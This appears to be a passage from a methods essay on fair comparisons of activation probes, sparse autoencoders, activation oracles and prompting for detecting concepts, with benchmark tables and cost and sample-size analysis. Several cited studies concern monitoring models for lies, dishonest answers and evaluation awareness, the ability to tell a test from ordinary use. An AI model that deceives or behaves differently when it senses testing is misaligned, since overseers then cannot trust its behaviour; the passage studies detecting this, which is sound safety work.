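| Test examples | The same texts, with none left out | The same texts, with none left out |

Testing two methods on the same activations can still favour one of them. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their main experiments at layer 20 because their baselines did best there, but the SAE probes might have done better at another layer. A poor layer could also hurt SAE probes more, because a probe on the full activation can add up many weakly related directions, while a sparse probe uses only a few latents.

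It is hard to give different methods equal information about the concept. A prompted model gets a description of it, while a linear probe has to learn it from examples. A vague description puts the prompted model at a disadvantage, and the probe can learn an accidental regularity in the examples instead of the concept.

A method can also benefit from being trained on the same scoring that the test uses. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) introduced AVPO, which reconstructs a text from a single activation and has a separate language model, Qwen3-32B, answer questions from the reconstruction. Qwen3-32B also supplied the rewards for training AVPO and graded the answers in the test. The competing methods had no such rewards and answered the questions directly, with smaller models. Some of AVPO's lead may therefore come from training on the grader's rewards and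 from using a stronger model to write its answers.

Two methods given the same test examples can still be scored on different ones if one method can decline to answer. Bauer and colleagues asked an activation oracle to name a secret word that a model had learned to avoid saying, and the oracle's accuracy was 46.6%. They then drew ten answers for each item and kept only the items on which at least eight agreed. Precision rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items remained, so the oracle named the right word on about 18% of the full set. The filter is useful to an auditor who can tolerate unanswered items, but the 94.3% should not be compared with another method's accuracy on every item.

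### Computing cost

A detection method has a one-off cost F, a cost c for each new concept, and a cost t for checking one text for one concept. For m concepts and n texts, the total is

cost = F + m·c + m·n·t

For a linear probe, F is zero and c and t are tiny. Prompting takes almost no compute until there are texts to process, but t is a call to a language model. SAEs and activation oracles have a large F, which matters less as the number of concepts grows. Training the 8-billion-parameter oracle took 10 GPU-hours, which works out to 72 GPU-seconds per concept if 500 concepts share it, but the full 10 hours if there is only one. With one concept, a probe is hard to beat, particularly since Bauer and colleagues found that oracles they trained on narrow tasks consistently matched linear probes but never significantly exceeded them.

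The value of t depends on what else the user is running. A company monitoring its own model already has the activations, as McKenzie and colleagues assumed when they estimated how much compute their probes use. Someone who has to run a 70-billion-parameter model just to get activations should include the compute for that run.

Zhao and colleagues list their GPU-hours, so readers can see how a ranking depends on compute. The table covers methods that use Llama-3.1-8B to decode its own activations. LatentQA and UAV are earlier methods that, like activation oracles, answer questions directly from an activation. The scores run from 0 to 1 and are averaged over questions about a text's gist and its details. The AVPO hours are the sum of the typical GPU-hours for its stages, assuming that the figure listed for preference optimisation, the stage that uses the judge's rewards, is for one round.

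| Method | GPU-hours to train | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | 15 | 0.475 |
| UAV | 23 | 0.492 |
| Activation oracle | 24 | 0.423 |
| AVPO after one round | about 26 | 0.511 |
| AVPO after four rounds | about 67 | 0.608 |

With roughly equal compute, AVPO leads UAV by 0.02. After four rounds the lead is 0.12, but AVPO has then used almost three times as much compute. The larger lead is still meaningful, because Zhao and colleagues trained the oracle and LatentQA until they stopped improving on validation data, so more of the same training would probably not have helped them. Being able to use more compute is an advantage for users who have it. But a claim that AVPO extracts more for the same compute can only be based on the 0.02 lead.

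### An SAE's unlabelled pretraining

An SAE learns from a very large number of unlabelled activations before anyone chooses a concept. Whether a comparison should count this training depends on who is using the SAE. If a public SAE exists for the model and layer, the user doesn't have to train one, just as the user of a linear probe doesn't have to pretrain the language model. If the model is new or private, somebody has to train the SAE, and a claim that it is useful as a tool should account for the data and compute required.

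For the representation claim, the baseline needs to match the SAE's data but not its cost. An SAE probe that beats a raw probe may do so because of the extra unlabelled text rather than the sparse dictionary. A better control would fit another unsupervised method, such as PCA, to the same unlabelled activations and train the same classifier on its output. If the SAE probe does worse than the raw probe, the result is more telling because the SAE probe had the same labels and far more unlabelled data.

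### Trained methods and untrained prompts

Comparing a trained probe with an untrained prompt is fair for the tool claim if the user is choosing between those two. But training a probe requires labels, and a user who has labels could also put some labeled examples in the prompt or fine-tune the language model on them, so a prompt without examples isn't the strongest text baseline. McKenzie and colleagues included baselines for users with and without labels.

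Zhao and colleagues put trained and training-free methods in one table. Patchscopes and SelfIE, which insert the activation into an unmodified language model and prompt the model with a question about it, scored 0.027 and 0.120. This was far below the trained methods, which were trained on 331,520 question-answer pairs from the same six families of text as the test. The gap shows how much this training helps, not that Patchscopes and SelfIE would be worse designs for a user with no such data.

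The same problem arises when researchers compare activation oracles with a prompted model that reads the text, because the oracle has been trained to answer questions about similar contexts and the prompted model hasn't. Bauer and colleagues describe a matched control in which a model trains on the same objective but gets the preceding text instead of the activations. They ran it once, early in the project, and performance was similar, but they were too unsure of the result to offer it as strong evidence. If the result held on every task, they write, oracles would be no more useful than text for monitoring, but could still show whether a particular activation contains a piece of information.

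### Matching the input of activation oracles

An activation can carry information from all the earlier text, because the model's attention layers pass information forward. But one vector can hold only a limited amount, and the information needed to answer a question may be spread over many tokens. Bauer and colleagues tested how much this matters on a backtracking task, where the oracle has to explain why a model is about to revise its line of reasoning. The original oracle's answers scored 1.26 out of 5 for correctness with only the final token's activation, and 2.10 with the activations of the last 50 tokens.

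The baseline was Qwen3-8B, the model under study, which answered the same question with access to the full text. The oracle did worse than this baseline when given only the final token, matched it at about 20 tokens and beat it at 50, so the choice of window would have changed a researcher's conclusion. For the tool claim, 50 tokens is the fairer choice, since a user who has the text and the model can supply as many activations as they like. Bauer and colleagues recommend trying several windows in any comparison with a text baseline, and use at least 20 tokens by default in their own benchmark.

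Zhao and colleagues made the opposite choice in September 2026. They gave every method only the activation of the last token, retrained the trainable methods on this input, and tested them on texts of at most 64 tokens. No method can score higher by using more of the text, so the design is well suited to showing which one recovers the most from a single vector.

It can't show which method a user with all the activations should choose. The oracle has the lowest score of the trained methods in the table above, but it can take many activations at once, and the backtracking result suggests that this might improve its score a lot. AVPO might improve too, and Zhao and colleagues leave richer inputs to future work. Bauer and colleagues' curve can't show that activations contain something the text lacks, because their text baseline wasn't trained for the task.

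### The dispute over supervised probing

Many researchers object that a supervised probe is the wrong opponent for an SAE, even with equal labels, layers and tokens. The argument runs as follows:

1. The test starts from a concept that a person has chosen and labelled.
2. A linear probe learns from those labels the direction that best separates the positives from the negatives. With plenty of clean labels, it is close to the ideal tool for this test.
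3. An SAE computes its latents from the same activation and loses some information on the way, so a probe on the latents starts with less.
4. An SAE learns without labels, so its latents may follow categories of the model's own that differ slightly from the labeller's.
5. An SAE could therefore find the model's categories perfectly and still lose, so its loss says little about whether it found them.

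The claim that probes are close to ideal has good support when labels are plentiful. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses synthetic activations built from known features, so the correct labels are known. Logistic regression on two million sampled activations reached a mean AUROC of 0.9999 and a mean F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached an F1 of about 0.88. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports a similar gap in a model of particle physics data, where a linear probe predicts angular reconstruction error with an AUROC of 0.925 but no single latent passes the paper's validation criteria.

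The SAEs' lower F1 on the synthetic benchmark is also evidence against them. The labels there are the true features, so a mismatch between the model's categories and the labeller's can't explain the lower score. The SAEs recovered the features imperfectly, at least on this benchmark.

An SAE probe can in principle beat a linear probe on the raw activations, even though the SAE's latents contain no new information, because the SAE's encoder isn't linear. Suppose an activation is a single number x, and a text is positive when x is above 1 or below −1. No linear probe on x can separate the classes, since the positives lie on both sides of the negatives. But the latents ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) add up to the absolute value of x, which separates the classes perfectly.

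Labels are also often scarce or noisy, and then a linear probe is no longer close to ideal. Kantamneni and colleagues chose such conditions because SAEs seemed more likely to help there, but the SAEs still didn't help on average. They concede that even a dictionary of the model's true representations might offer only a mild advantage in probing. Sam Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, went further in 2025, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that linear probes had beaten SAE probes at detecting harmful intent. He argued that such experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which could be false even if SAEs worked perfectly.

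Marks would accept a test in which people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a small automated version, in which a language model ranked eight latents by their relevance to the concept. In two of three tasks, dropping the less relevant latents raised AUROC on shifted test texts by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it.

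Neel Nanda, who co-authored the DeepMind post and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, replied to Marks that if the case for SAEs is that they are useful, they should help with tasks people care about. Detecting harmful intent is such a task, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes work and SAEs don't. He added that he would have been happy if SAEs had done slightly worse than the probes, but that a large gap implies the SAEs failed to find the right concepts.

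Nanda is right about the tool claim. Someone who has labels and wants a detector for a known concept should start with a linear probe, even though the probe had an easier task. His inference from the size of the gap is less secure, partly because, as he acknowledges, harmful intent may not be a true concept for the model. In that case, the SAE could be accurate and still be the wrong tool.

Another reply is that detecting known concepts isn't the best use of SAEs. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) distinguishes tasks that take a concept as input, such as probing and steering, from tasks that produce one as output. The negative results concern the first kind. In the second kind, for example, a health researcher who wants to know what predicts an outcome doesn't yet have a concept to label, so they can't train a supervised probe.

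As a small example, the DeepMind team used SAE latents to find formatting differences between its harmful and harmless texts, and removed those differences before training any probes. The linear probes outperformed the SAE-based method, but they had benefited from this SAE-guided cleanup.

Discovery claims also need matched baselines, which should start without being given the concept. PCA is one candidate, but in the neutrino model it merged two properties into one direction, while the SAE kept them apart. Simple methods can do well, though. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE latent to find that the AI-written texts in one dataset ended in a full stop more often than the human ones. They then found the same flaw by running an ordinary logistic regression classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and checking where it scored highest. The classifier gives only its strongest cue,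 while an SAE offers many separate ones. In the discussion of the DeepMind post, a commenter replied to Marks that it was still unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that need no access to activations or no expensive training beforehand.

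## Labelled examples: how many each method gets

Difference-in-means needs labelled examples, but an SAE latent can serve as a detector without any. A comparison between the two therefore also reflects this difference in labels, unless the researcher uses the same labels to choose the latent. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues tested SAEs with and without using labels to choose the latent, so their results show how much of the SAE's shortfall came from having no labels.

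### How AxBench works

Wu and colleagues tested methods at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. They used the versions of these open Google models that are trained to follow instructions. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts, such as "References to rental services and associated equipment", from a public list of descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini wrote most of these descriptions.

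Each concept has 144 training examples, half of them positive, and about 72 test examples. Each example is an instruction followed by a response. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive responses by working the concept into an answer. The ordinary negatives are responses from the Gemma model under study, and all concepts share them. The 36,216 training texts per layer are consistent with 72 positives for each of the 500 concepts plus only 216 shared negatives. The hard negatives, which use a related word in another sense, appear only in the test set.

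GPT-4o mini wrote the positives but not the training negatives, so a trained detector could partly learn to recognise the writer as well as the concept. That would help it on the ordinary test negatives, but not on the hard ones, which GPT-4o mini also wrote.

The table gives the mean AUROC over the 500 concepts.

| Method | Use of the training examples | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Mean |
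|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | Fits a direction | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | Fits a direction | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1 | Fits a direction | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.938 |
| Prompted GPT-4o mini | None | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 | 0.929 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | Chooses a latent | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 | 0.917 |
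| Bag of words | Fits word weights | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| Supervised steering vector | Fits a direction to positives | 0.934 | 0.950 | 0.910 | 0.854 | 0.912 |
| Linear artificial tomography | Ignores the contrast between classes | 0.742 | 0.809 | 0.572 | 0.725 | 0.712 |
| SAE latent chosen by description | None | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.695 |
| PCA | Ignores the contrast between classes | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.559 | 0.622 | 0.652 |
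| Integrated gradients | Fits a classifier | 0.440 | 0.375 | 0.508 | 0.383 | 0.426 |
| Input-times-gradient | Fits a classifier | 0.243 | 0.217 | 0.193 | 0.330 | 0.246 |

ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, trains one direction to both detect and steer, while the supervised steering vector is trained only to steer. Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among the top three methods.

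### How much of the gap came from labels

The SAE has two rows in the table. The lower one uses the latent whose description became the concept as the detector. For the higher one, Wu and colleagues took each latent's maximum activation on each training text, computed its AUROC on the 144 examples, and kept the best latent. This raised the mean AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, compared with 0.942 for difference-in-means. Using labels therefore closed about 90% of the gap (0.222 of 0.247). The share ranges from 82% at layer 20 of the smaller model to 95% at layer 31 of the larger one.

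The remaining gap of 0.025 is small compared with the original gap, but it isn't negligible. The latent chosen by its description puts 30.5% of positive-negative pairs in the wrong order, compared with 8.3% for the latent chosen with labels and 5.8% for difference-in-means. The latent chosen with labels therefore still makes over 40% more ordering errors than difference-in-means. Wu and colleagues write in their abstract that SAEs "are not competitive" at detection, which fits the latent chosen by its description (AUROC 0.695) but is too strong for the one chosen with labels (0.917).

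The labels changed only which latent Wu and colleagues used, not the latents themselves, so most of the SAE's deficit came from using the wrong latent for the test texts. An inaccurate or vague description is enough to cause this. One of the concepts is "Statements about the nature and condition of entities", and what GPT-4o mini wrote for it may not resemble the texts that activate the latent. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the poor SAE scores are partly due to the limits of automatic descriptions, which often focus on single tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

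*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes the use of labels more explicit than earlier work did. It reruns the detection test at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and sorts methods by whether they use labels to build a detector, to select one from an existing dictionary, or not at all. Its own method builds a dictionary of regions of activation space without labels, then uses the training examples to select one region per concept. This method reaches a mean AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.911 for the SAE latent chosen with labels and 0.946 for difference-in-means. A dictionary built without labels can therefore come within 0.009 of difference-in-means, and the other 0.026 of the SAE's deficit at that layer is probably specific to the SAE.

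*MAxBench* (2026) also selects latents with labelled positives and negatives. It turns each latent into a yes-or-no detector at several thresholds and measures how well the detector's output correlates with the labels. *Retrieval is Enough* chooses its latents by description, for ten AxBench concepts at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. In the full benchmark, latents chosen by description average 0.659 at this layer, against 0.907 for those chosen with labels. Beating latents chosen by description is a reasonable test for a method that needs no labels, but it doesn't show that the method beats the best latent in the dictionary.

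### Reservations about the remaining gap

Taking the concepts from the SAE's own descriptions favours the SAE, because every concept is supposed to have a latent. But mistakes in the descriptions can also lower the SAE's score, while difference-in-means learns from whatever texts GPT-4o mini wrote. Using labels to choose the latent removes much of this disadvantage, except when no latent matches a concept's texts well.

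There were also no SAEs for the smaller model, the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, so Wu and colleagues used SAEs trained on the base model, the version before instruction tuning. This mismatch can't explain the low scores in general, because the latents chosen by description did worse on the 9B model, where the SAEs had been trained on the instruction-tuned version. When the latents are chosen with labels, the average gap to difference-in-means is 0.030 on the 2B model and 0.023 on the 9B model, so the mismatch may account for a little of the gap. Even that is uncertain, because the two models also differ in size and in their dictionaries.

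The most serious reservation is that AxBench allows only one latent per concept. An SAE may split a concept such as rental services into separate latents for cars, flats and tools, each of which activates on only some of the positive examples. An SAE probe could combine these latents using the same 144 labels, but AxBench doesn't include one. Its results therefore can't show how well the whole dictionary represents a concept.

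Difference-in-means also gets more out of each label, because it uses the examples to set thousands of numbers, one for each entry of the activation, while selecting a latent uses them for a single choice. For the representation claim, the best single entry of the raw activation would be a more closely matched baseline. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) makes this kind of comparison between trained SAEs, untrained SAEs and single entries of the raw activation. For each of them, the experimenters use the same 600 texts only to choose one feature and its sign per class, then compute AUROC on another 1,200.

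The choice of latent also matters for steering. On Wu and colleagues' public steering leaderboard, the original SAE averages 0.166 over the two layers of the 9B model. A later entry by Arad and colleagues, who filter the latents first, averages 0.508.

### Why rankings change with the number of examples

AxBench compares the methods at one training size, and their order could be different at another. Difference-in-means only has to estimate two averages. Suppose an activation has p entries with equal and independent noise, and the true class averages are δ standard deviations apart. With m examples per class, the errors in the averages tilt the estimated direction away from the true one, and the separation along it is approximately

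δ / √(1 + 2p/(mδ²))

For p = 2,000 and δ = 4, the expected AUROC is about 0.71 with 10 examples per class, 0.88 with 50 and 0.99 with 500. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer than 2,000 directions, so difference-in-means usually needs fewer examples to reach these values.

When the noise in each entry is independent, difference-in-means finds the best possible direction once it has enough data. When entries share noise, as in the earlier example of the bridge and tourism, its performance levels off below the best possible, while logistic regression can adjust its direction to cancel the shared noise. To do this, logistic regression has to learn from the examples how the entries vary together, and 2,000 entries form about two million pairs. It doesn't need to estimate the relation within each pair separately, but with few examples it will fit accidental patterns as well as real ones.

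The L2 penalty determines how much a small training set hurts logistic regression. With equal numbers of positives and negatives and a very strong penalty, logistic regression's weights point along μ⁺ − μ⁻, the same direction as difference-in-means. If researchers retune the penalty at each training size, logistic regression can stay close to difference-in-means while data is scarce and move away from it as data accumulates. If they use a weak penalty at every size, logistic regression will look much worse on small training sets.

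Selecting a latent also becomes more reliable with more labels. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 latents and all of them give random scores. With five positives and five negatives, there are 252 equally likely ways to order the two classes, and only one puts every positive above every negative, so about 65 latents would reach an AUROC of 1 by luck. With ten of each, the chance of a perfect order is one in 184,756, so probably none would. Real latents are often zero, which makes perfect scores by luck less common, but a handful of labels is still too few to search a large dictionary.

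### Learning curves

A learning curve plots a method's test score against the number of labelled examples it used. With the invented numbers below, two papers could reach opposite conclusions even though neither contains a mistake.

| Labelled examples | Difference-in-means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 500 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5,000 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

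A paper that trains on 100 examples would report that difference-in-means beats logistic regression by 0.06 AUROC, while one that trains on 5,000 would report that logistic regression wins by 0.05. Readers might attribute the disagreement to the models or the concepts, when the only difference is the training size. Plotting AUROC against training size would show that the methods cross at about 500 examples, which is more useful to a practitioner than either ranking.

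Researchers should therefore report learning curves instead of results at a single training-set size. Wu and colleagues drew one only for ReFT-r1, on ten concepts with 6 to 144 examples. Its scores eventually levelled off, although the trend for detection on the 9B model was unclear. Without curves for difference-in-means and the linear probe, we can't tell from AxBench whether their tie at 144 examples would hold at 20 or 2,000.

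Real curves can cross too. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trains probes on six models' activations to predict when a model should call an external tool, using between 90 and 900 examples:

| Model | 90 examples | 225 | 450 | 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.813 | 0.872 | 0.880 | 0.894 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.936 | 0.948 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.882 | 0.929 | 0.937 | 0.957 |
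| Qwen3-32B | 0.887 | 0.926 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.823 | 0.885 | 0.914 | 0.927 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.826 | 0.908 | 0.916 | 0.936 |

Qwen3-4B has the highest AUROC with 90 examples and the third highest with 900. The differences among the top three are small and could be noise. The change for Llama-3.3-70B is clearer, as it trails Qwen3-4B by 0.068 with 90 examples and by only 0.012 with 900.

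Training size can change the gap between two methods without changing which one scores higher. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to detect lies by four language models. Some networks could use the models' hidden layers, and others had only the reply and at most a summary of its token probabilities. Going from 100 to 3,000 labelled transcripts raised AUROC from about 0.73 to 0.90 without hidden layers and from about 0.92 to 0.98 with one hidden layer. The advantage of activations therefore fell from about 0.19 to 0.08. A researcher who tested only with 100 transcripts would have greatly overstated the advantage for an auditor with plenty of data.

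More labels can make a detector worse on data unlike its training data. Goyal and colleagues tested the networks on new kinds of lies. Networks with hidden layers had steady scores up to about 560 labelled transcripts, after which their scores usually declined, while their scores on the original kind of lie kept rising.

The number of labelled texts can also overstate how much material a method has to learn from. Goyal and colleagues' transcripts come from about 450 statements per model, with 6 to 12 transcripts per statement. Training used 70% of the statements, so the 3,000 transcripts cover only about 315 different statements. When many examples are variations on the same item, papers should report the number of distinct items alongside the number of labels.

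### Few positives and many negatives

An auditor studying rare behaviour, such as deception by a deployed model, might have thousands of negative examples and only a few positives. The total number of labelled examples is then misleading, because one more positive helps much more than one more negative.

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) studied this situation on two tasks, detecting spam from the activations of Gemma-2-9B and detecting dishonest answers from those of Llama-3.3-70B. They trained each probe on a small number of positives and either the same number of negatives or a large fixed set of negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). They weighted the training loss of their linear and SAE probes so that both classes counted equally, and tested every probe on balanced data.

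The table shows what the extra negatives added, averaged over the five probes with the highest AUROC. Recall is at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Task | Positives | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |

The formula for the noise in a difference between two averages explains most of this pattern. The variance of μ⁺ − μ⁻ is proportional to 1/m⁺ + 1/m⁻, where m⁺ and m⁻ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With five of each, the sum is 0.40. With five positives and 1,750 negatives, it is 0.20, the same as with ten of each. Adding unlimited negatives to a small balanced set therefore helps no more than doubling the set. By 50 positives, the learning curve is usually too flat for doubling to matter much.

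The gain also didn't carry over reliably to other data. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails. With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031. With 50 to 150 positives, they lowered both.

They also had GPT-4o mini write more spam examples based on the real ones. For the five best probes, doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real positives. At ten or twenty times the original number, the average score fell, although SAE probes kept improving. A probe that compares a text with the two class averages got much worse. The number of generated positives alone could therefore change how a paper ranks the methods.

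In their main results, Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed the probes' settings in advance, because someone with three positives can't spare any for validation. But they took the layer for the spam task and the number of latents for the SAE probe from what Kantamneni and colleagues had found with far more data. In an appendix, they chose each probe's penalty strength by cross-validation on a separate balanced pool. The horizontal axis of those plots counts only the positives used to train the final probe and leaves out the labels used for tuning, as the appendix states. A point at three positives therefore shows how a probe performs with three training positives and a well-chosen penalty strength, but an auditor with only three positives in total might not find that strength. To compare methods fairly by the number of labels they use, the axis should include every label used for fitting, tuning or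 selection.

### Trained probes and zero-shot prompts

Zero-shot prompting means asking a model about a concept without giving it any examples. Its score doesn't depend on the number of labels, so it appears as a horizontal line on a learning-curve plot. A trained probe usually starts below this line and may rise above it as labels are added. If it does, the crossing point shows how many labels are needed to make a probe worthwhile.

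Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, drew such curves at OpenAI, using activations from a version of GPT-4o. The tasks were to detect harassment and violence in 2,610 passages labelled by experts, wrong answers to 10,000 factual questions and answers, and positive sentiment in about 10,000 film reviews. The zero-shot score was the difference between the model's logits, its raw scores before they become probabilities, for "Yes" and "No". They compared it with three trained methods:

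- A raw probe is a logistic regression on the last token's activation when the model reads the passage normally.
- A prompted probe does the same after the model has read the passage and a question about the concept.
- An SAE probe uses each latent's maximum over the tokens and keeps the 1,000 latents that best separate the classes.

The prompted probe generally needed the fewest labels, and its advantage over the raw probe was largest when data was scarce. With enough data, any of the three could outperform the zero-shot prompt, and all three were much better than the prompt at detecting wrong answers. Tillman and Mossing plot these crossovers for each task but don't give a general number of examples. They advise starting with the zero-shot prompt if compute isn't a constraint, and using activations once training data is plentiful.

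A stronger prompt would probably move the crossing to the right. Tillman and Mossing say their zero-shot scores are probably pessimistic, because they put little effort into the wording and didn't let the model reason before answering. Adding 1 to 32 labelled examples to the prompt didn't help, and for harassment and violence more examples tended to make the results worse, perhaps because the passages were long. They didn't test fine-tuning, but report anecdotally that a much smaller fine-tuned model, trained on more data, matched or slightly exceeded their best methods on the moderation tasks.

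The labels used for the low end of the curves are also hard to count. Tillman and Mossing chose the layer, the penalty and the number of latents in sweeps, then kept those settings for the comparison. So a probe trained on a few positives benefited from labels that the axis doesn't include, as in Tyagi and Heimersheim's cross-validated plots.

A comparison with a prompt also needs test data that wasn't selected by prompting. Tyagi and Heimersheim wanted to know whether a probe detects spam when the model itself recognises it, so they kept only emails that the model had classified correctly when prompted. The model's "Yes" score is therefore higher than its "No" score for every remaining spam email and lower for every remaining non-spam email, which makes the prompt's AUROC exactly 1. This test set is fine for comparing probes with each other, but no probe could beat the prompt on it.

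### A test case in code security

*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) compares linear probes that were trained and tuned on labels with prompts that were not. Wiryadi trained a probe for each of five open models on pairs of Python functions, one vulnerable and one repaired, covering four types of weakness. He chose the layer, pooling rule and penalty by cross-validation on the same labelled collection, keeping all code from a project together so that the probe couldn't gain from having seen similar code.

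The main test used 147 real vulnerabilities of other types, each repaired by changing a single function. It measured the win rate, the share of cases where the vulnerable function scores above its repaired version. This is like AUROC restricted to matched pairs, and chance is again 50%. Wiryadi asked the same models whether each function was vulnerable and scored the answer by the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". Some prompts included examples of other weakness types, and some asked the model to reason first.

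| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | DeepSeek-Coder 33B | Devstral-Small | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 61.2% | 66.2% | 60.8% | 66.9% | 63.4% |
| Prompt without examples | 43.8% | 49.0% | 33.6% | 48.6% | 50.3% |
| Prompt with examples | 44.5% | 56.5% | 35.4% | 45.6% | 49.3% |
| Prompt with reasoning | 57.8% | 55.5% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 56.2% |

The probe outperformed the prompts in all fifteen comparisons. Its lead was statistically significant for three of the five models against the prompt without examples, for four against the prompt with examples, and for only one against the prompt with reasoning. Its average lead fell from about 19 percentage points against the prompt without examples to 10 against the prompt with reasoning.

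This is reasonable evidence that the probe is useful for a narrow task. A team that has labelled pairs and uses one of these models to review code would rank a function and its repair more accurately with the probe than with a plain yes-or-no question. The test is demanding because the probe had never seen these types of weakness. It is much less certain that the probe also beats a prompt with reasoning, and a win rate of 61% to 67% is modest. Wiryadi also notes that the probe doesn't yet have a threshold for judging a single function.

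The title makes a broader claim, that activations hold a signal missing from the model's output. The experiment can't separate that signal from the effect of training, because the probe learned what a repaired function looks like from labelled pairs and the prompts included none. A classifier trained on the code itself might have learned the same thing without using activations.

DeepSeek-Coder shows how much even a few labels could matter. Its win rate without examples was 33.6%, well below chance, so it usually gave the repaired function the higher "Yes" score. Reversing the sign would give about 66%, above the probe's 60.8%. This figure comes from fewer cases because the model often failed to give a verdict, and a researcher would have to choose the sign on the training pairs, where the same reversal might not appear. Still, only the probe had labels for choosing its sign. A fairer test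 of the broader claim would fine-tune each model's yes-or-no answer on the probe's training pairs, then compare it with the probe on the same 147 vulnerabilities.

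## Hyperparameter search and the choice of layer and pooling

Two methods can have the same labelled examples and still be compared unfairly, because researchers also choose settings for each one. A linear probe needs a penalty strength, a layer and a pooling rule. An SAE probe needs all three, plus a dictionary and a number of latents. Researchers usually try several combinations and keep the best. If they choose it by its score on the test set, the score they report is too high. If they choose on validation data but try far more combinations for one method than for the other, both scores are accurate, but part of the difference comes from the extra search. A separate test set prevents inflated scores but doesn't correct for unequal search, which readers can't detect unless the paper reports how many combinations were tried for each method.

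### Choosing on the test set

Suppose ten configurations of a probe all have a true AUROC of 0.90, and each measured AUROC has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. That is roughly the noise from a balanced test set of 100 texts. The highest of the ten measured values is 0.946 on average, so a researcher who reports it overstates the probe's AUROC by 0.046. In general,

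inflation = σ × m(n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and m(n) is the average value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Configurations tried | m(n) | Inflation when σ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.046 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 0.061 |
| 80 | 2.43 | 0.073 |

If a researcher reports the best of 80 layers for one method and the best of ten penalties for another, equally good method, the first method will appear better by about 0.027.

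The inflation is usually smaller in practice, because researchers test all the configurations on the same texts. A mislabelled text lowers every score at once, and neighbouring layers have similar activations. If the noise in any two configurations has correlation ρ, the inflation falls to

σ × √(1 − ρ) × m(n)

With ρ = 0.75, it is half as large, or 0.023 for ten configurations and 0.036 for 80.

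In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. They computed difference-in-means directions from six training sets at each of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, for a total of 480 probes. For each training set, they kept the layer with the highest AUROC on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark of what models know about themselves. They then reported the AUROC on the same data, which ranged from 0.642 to 0.829 across the six selected probes.

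The probe Nguyen and colleagues used in later experiments had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction at the same layer. The probe's score is the best of 80, while only one random direction was tried, so the comparison favours the probe. This advantage is far too small to explain the gap, since the probe's score would still be near 0.75 if it were inflated by the full 0.07. But the top four probes are within 0.035 of each other, so their order is not reliable. Nguyen and colleagues also tested the six probes on other datasets, where the one they chose generalised best. This is a better reason for choosing it than its AUROC on the data used to pick the layer.

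Choosing on validation data inflates the winner's validation score in the same way, so a paper should not report that score as its result. In *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, Buturović (2026) measured the gap between validation and test AUROC on medical images. Each tuning run tried 50 configurations, retrained the winner on all the development data, and tested it on a large separate set. With 100 chest X-rays, a 20% validation split has only 20 images, about five of which show pneumonia. Replacing that split with five-fold cross-validation, which uses every image for validation once, reduced the average gap by 0.116. With 3,000 X-rays, the reduction was only 0.012. The gap includes underestimates as well as overestimates, so it does not measure inflation alone.

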